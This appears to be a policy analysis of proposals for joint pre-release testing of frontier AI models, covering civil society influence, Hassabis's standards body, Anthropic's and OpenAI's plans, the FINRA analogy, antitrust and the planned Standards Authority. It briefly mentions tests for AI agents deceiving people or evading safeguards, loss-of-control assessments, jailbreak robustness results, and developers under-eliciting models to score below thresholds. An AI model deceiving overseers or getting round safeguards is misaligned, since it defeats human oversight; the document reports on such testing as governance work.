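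Writing a test, running it and judging the result are separate jobs. A developer can explain how its model uses tools and draft some of the tasks, while somebody else runs the final version and decides what the score means. This works only if companies give up real control. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

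Companies might also choose tests that they can pass. A committee of developers would have a reason to avoid a safeguard test that embarrassed a member, and to keep an old test on which everyone scored well. xAI showed this temptation when it dropped its draft thresholds after Grok 4 exceeded them.

The 2025 exercise is some evidence against this, because Anthropic published tests in which a rival's model did better than its own, and OpenAI did the same. But neither company had a launch that depended on the results. For tests that can delay a release, developers should agree on the list of tests before they see any scores, and outsiders should be able to add to it. The developer would then have to report every result, including those from tests it considered unfair.

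The complaint about everyday harms is harder to answer. The Forum concentrates on large risks to public safety and security, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Specialists in those fields have good reason to keep to what they know, and an expert on pathogens may not know how a chatbot should talk to a distressed teenager. But people in distress are already using chatbots, while an AI-assisted pandemic is still only a possibility.

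Developers do some testing for such harms, as Anthropic does for sycophancy and delusions, but most funding and early access go to testing for severe risks. A separate programme with its own budget and experts would be better than adding a few questions to a bioweapons test.

### Where has civil society had a say?

Outsiders have had the most influence where they wrote the test, though developers can still decline to take part. SecureBio decided what a useful virology question looked like, and companies and regulators can now use its work, although developers partly funded it. METR has gone further and proposed what developers should measure. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers the analysis of incidents inside a company, whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

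The consortium that NIST set up around its AI safety work was broader, starting with more than 200 organisations. According to Taylor, it developed norms on child safety, biological defence and labelling AI-generated material, which spread among the participating companies. It is the best example of outsiders helping to choose the subjects. Taylor regrets that the government's own small team had neither the money nor the access to work inside the frontier developers, so the consortium's broad membership did not provide a close view of unreleased models.

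MLCommons, a non-profit that brings together several kinds of organisation, produces the AILuminate tests of safety and security. One of these tests compared how 39 models behaved in normal use and under jailbreak attack, and all of them did worse under attack. A developer that published only the normal-use score would have made its model look safer than it was.

Elsewhere outsiders have had much less say. All six board members listed in the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report worked for member companies. The Forum's cyber programme draws on academia, industry and government, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, which does not mention civil society. FedScoop's account of DualChem names no civil society group either. Chemical safety organisations might have known about accidents and poisonings that neither Scale nor a security agency had considered.

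Outside groups with a real say in the tests would choose some of the topics, see the results, and be able to publish disagreements. Groups that lack computing power would need funding for it, preferably from a source that no single developer controls. Otherwise, only organisations that already have good relations with developers could afford to take part.

The Forum is accepting comments on its jailbreak scale until 21 December 2026. It released the first version before asking the public for comments, and it will review them "in consultation with our members". It could show how much outside opinion affects the scale by publishing the comments with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

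## What joint testing body have developers proposed?

The Frontier Model Forum can advise its members on testing, but it can't delay a release. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each proposed something stronger. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It does not appear to have launched by early December, and the plan no longer includes the federal oversight the companies first wanted.

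### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed that the US set up a standards body, under federal oversight, to test the most capable models before release. He argued that a commercial and geopolitical race was moving AI forward faster than anyone could understand it. Hassabis was still running Google DeepMind at the time. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

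The body would choose a set of benchmarks and thresholds. Any model that met them would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". Other models, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt. This definition would cover a model that performed well despite being trained with little computing power, which a threshold based on computing power could miss. But somebody would have to test a model before knowing whether the rules cover it. A developer that wanted to avoid review could run the benchmarks without drawing out the model's full abilities and report a score just below the threshold.

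Hassabis wants the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He doesn't say how many seats they would have or whether the companies could outvote them. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests relevant to national security. Further tests would check for signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards.

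Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Kahn (2026) describes this as at least 30 days in *A FINRA for AI?*, but in Hassabis's wording 30 days is the maximum, as it is in President Trump's June executive order. A full 30 days would leave time for automated tests and expert probing, but not for an uplift study like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices in 2025.

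Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. This is the most important step in the proposal, but Hassabis gives no date for it and does not say who would decide when the tests were ready. Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, understood the practical case for starting with volunteers but asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He is right to ask for one, because a company comfortable with the voluntary stage could keep finding reasons why the tests needed more work.

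The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy for models. Even quarterly updates may be too slow, because Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about four weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and both models could have been tested on the same questions. A full 30-day review of Carbon would have had to start at about the time Google announced Argon.

The body would consult developers on the first tests and later write its own held-out tests. This order is practical because much of the expertise is inside the companies. But it gives developers the most influence over the early tests, whose success would decide whether the scheme became mandatory.

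If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Hassabis mentions this only briefly and does not explain what evidence would justify a slowdown or how anyone would check that a company complied. The regular reviews would not cover models that a company keeps to itself, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want instead

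Anthropic had asked for stronger government powers a month earlier. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the plan, said that publishing test results was no longer enough. The full version, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

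These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Each would also engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its risk report. A federal agency would act on the results.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared this agency to the Federal Aviation Administration and wrote that it could block a release "from Day 1". The framework itself is milder. It gives policymakers a range of options and says they could begin with a lighter approach. In the version it describes most fully, the agency could act if:

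- the developer had not completed or published the required reports
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards

The agency could then seek fines or stop the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

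One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting solely on its own assessment of the risk, and another would make it go to court. If Congress adopted the first, it would protect companies from political interference but make the choice of evaluator critical. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. It also says an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer. By that standard, its own choice of Accenture, a business partner, looks doubtful.

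OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would give the main role to CAISSI, the US testing centre. Once CAISSI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its own response to them.

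OpenAI would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISSI missed a legal deadline, even if the cause was a lack of staff or computers. Congress could therefore make this mandatory test optional in practice by underfunding the centre. OpenAI does ask for more money, faster hiring and a permanent legal basis for the centre, which would reduce the problem. Under its blueprint, outside assessors certified by CAISSI would also periodically examine powerful models in use inside companies, a source of danger that Hassabis's reviews would miss.

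The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law was at least as strong as the measures Anthropic proposes.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed an international forum. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that he raised the idea with government leaders at the G7 summit in France in June, where Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board. G20 leaders created that board in response to the Great Recession. Altman then set out his plan in the Financial Times, and ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para "tornar a IA segura para todos"* (2026) quotes it at length. The US would lead the forum, which would set standards, publish impartial analysis of what AI can do,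 and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules.

Access to frontier models is a strong incentive for other governments. The week before the summit, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which showed them what they could lose. But the forum needs American leadership, and in September the US opposed a global regulatory body at the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The US might find a smaller group of democracies that agreed standards among themselves more acceptable.

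| Proposal | Authority | Funding | Who writes the tests | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A self-regulatory organisation or public-private partnership under federal oversight | Mostly industry | The body, at first in consultation with developers and later on its own | None at first; later, a model must pass before deployment in the US |
| Anthropic's framework | A federal agency | Government or pooled money for evaluators | Developers run their own tests; independent evaluators make their own assessments | Fines, a ban on further models and, in extreme cases, limits on existing ones |
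| OpenAI's federal blueprint | CAISSI, with a permanent legal basis | Congress | CAISSI, which also sets standards for outside assessors | None; the developer decides |
| Altman's international forum | Participating countries, led by the US | Not specified | The forum sets standards; test authorship not specified | Indirect, through access to models |

### What FINRA has that an AI body would lack

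Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Brokers pay for it, but its power comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels loses that business, so firms can't simply leave when they dislike a rule.

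The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to it.

A body that AI companies set up by themselves would have none of this. A developer could refuse to join, or leave after a bad result, and still sell its model. The second stage of Hassabis's plan would make membership nearly compulsory, since a developer would need to pass the tests to reach American customers. But the companies cannot impose that requirement on their rivals, and creating it would probably take an act of Congress.

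In July, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an AI body under the SEC. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures dealers, so Kahn overstates the case in saying that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Either agency would struggle to judge the quality of an AI body's tests. The SEC, for example, could check whether the body had followed its own procedures, but its staff know little about how to assess a virology test.

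FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can risk offending one. If three AI companies funded the joint testing body equally, losing any one of them would cut its income by a third.

Even with its legal powers, FINRA has faced complaints that it is too lenient. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" but did not use it on any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, thought at least 13 firms qualified. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. An AI body with fewer powers could have the same problem.

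### Who should pay for what?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three current or former policy specialists, suggest a different structure in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They compare industry funding to credit-rating agencies taking money from the companies they rated, which damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the three specialists warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

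The proposal would divide the work by who pays for it. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest organisations would run the evaluations, for example RAND, for its security expertise, together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its civil rights work. Companies would commit both money and access to their models, including internal ones, in the same multi-year agreements, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

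This addresses the conflict of interest better than adding independent experts to a board. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the neutral funding, but writing standards costs much less than testing models at scale, so governments or foundations could probably afford it.

They would also have the body certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, whereas Hassabis would have each model pass a test. A model can change after it passes, which is a good reason to keep monitoring it. However, a company can follow a sound procedure and still release a dangerous model, so a body that certified only procedures would miss some of the problems that pre-release tests are meant to catch.

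Secrecy is a harder problem for an AI body than for FINRA. An AI body would have early access to every leading company's models, which would make it an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Hassabis hopes other countries will adopt the American framework, but he does not propose giving them a vote in his essay.

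### The cartel and antitrust objections

A cartel is a group of competitors who cooperate to limit competition. The charge is understandable because the leading developers propose to write tests that their rivals would have to pass. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process. A startup may not, and it could lose its funding over a delay that would cost Google a few weeks of sales.

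Hassabis's exemption partly addresses this concern, because a small company with an ordinary model would not have to submit anything. But a startup would lose the exemption when its model reaches the frontier, which is when the startup becomes a serious competitor. Making the process cheap for first-time applicants, with the larger companies covering the cost, would help more.

A developer can also support common standards without wanting three larger rivals to write them. Cohere, a Canadian company, signed November's Paris call, whose signatories agreed to develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Governments also signed the call, whereas the planned Standards Authority would be accountable only to the industry.

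The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared test for jailbreaks is fairly easy to defend, since it improves safety and leaves each company free to decide when to launch. An agreement to delay launches is much riskier, whatever the motive, because it keeps new products from customers. A body that certified auditors could also be sued by an auditor it rejected.

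FINRA has some protection from antitrust law because courts have been reluctant to apply it to rules that the SEC supervises. A private AI body couldn't count on that protection. In its blueprint, OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share information about threats, testing methods and incidents. That list does not include a joint slowdown, the part of Hassabis's plan that would most need legal protection.

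### Meta, open-weight models and China

The joint plan has powerful opponents. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before it would get involved.

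That condition gives any large company an effective veto. It also makes industry agreement a test of whether regulation is needed, although companies that expect to lose from a rule have a reason not to agree. But Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the White House Accord days later, so they do not seem to object to every form of coordination.

李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be in the Standards Authority's first round of assessments, though the Authority could cover them if their models crossed its thresholds. A long exemption would leave a large gap, because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

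Hassabis would apply the same tests to open and closed models from any country. That would work for a Chinese company that wanted to sell a service to Americans. If the company published its weights instead, a US body could do little to stop people from downloading them, though Congress could bar American cloud companies from hosting an untested model. OpenAI's blueprint suggests a narrower rule that would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

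Kahn points out that no rule about the American market would cover a government that built a powerful model for its own military and never offered it for sale. Managing that risk would take an agreement between states, and the companies' joint body would have no part in enforcing it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint body before Dario Amodei called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on the idea, which Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces to Hassabis's proposal.

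On 24 September The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. The day before, Altman had told the UN Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". But the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

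According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also work out what the companies' existing voluntary promises mean in practice, which could be useful because many of them are no more specific than "as appropriate".

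The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISSI had too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted the Authority to add its own evaluations. If the Authority leaves testing to others, the companies will be paying mainly for the standards, which Nguyen and colleagues say industry should never fund.

The group had considered several well-known people for senior posts but had not yet approached all of them. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a possible scientific adviser. Her experience would be valuable, but METR evaluates these companies' models, so she would be helping to set the qualifications for her own organisation's work. Paul Christiano, who advises CAISSI and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, was another possible adviser.

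On 28 September, Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of the year or early in 2027, and that nobody had set out what enforcement powers it would have. As of early December, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

The White House Accord has moved faster. Officials met its six signatory companies on 3 December, and the White House then published deadlines, quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The quoted passages do not mention the Standards Authority.

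Each company also agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. Unless the Authority opens and agrees on qualifications for auditors within weeks, each company will have chosen its own auditor, and the first auditors will start work before those qualifications exist.
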